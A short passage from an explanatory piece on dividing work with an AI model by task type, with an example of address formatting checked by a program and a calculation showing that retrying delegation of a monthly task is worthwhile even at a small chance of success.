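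A user can still divide the work by type of task. If a model has proved reliable at converting addresses into a standard format, and a program can confirm that none are missing, rereading each address adds little. The user can better spend that time on the parts that need judgement, such as deciding which customers to write to.

These divisions go out of date, and people who gave up on a model after an early failure may not notice. Some of Anthropic's engineers called the boundary of what they delegate a "moving target". For a monthly task like the one in the example, trying again takes 15 minutes of briefing and checking. A success would save up to 33 minutes a month, or almost 400 minutes a year, so the attempt is worth making even if it has only about a 4% chance of working.
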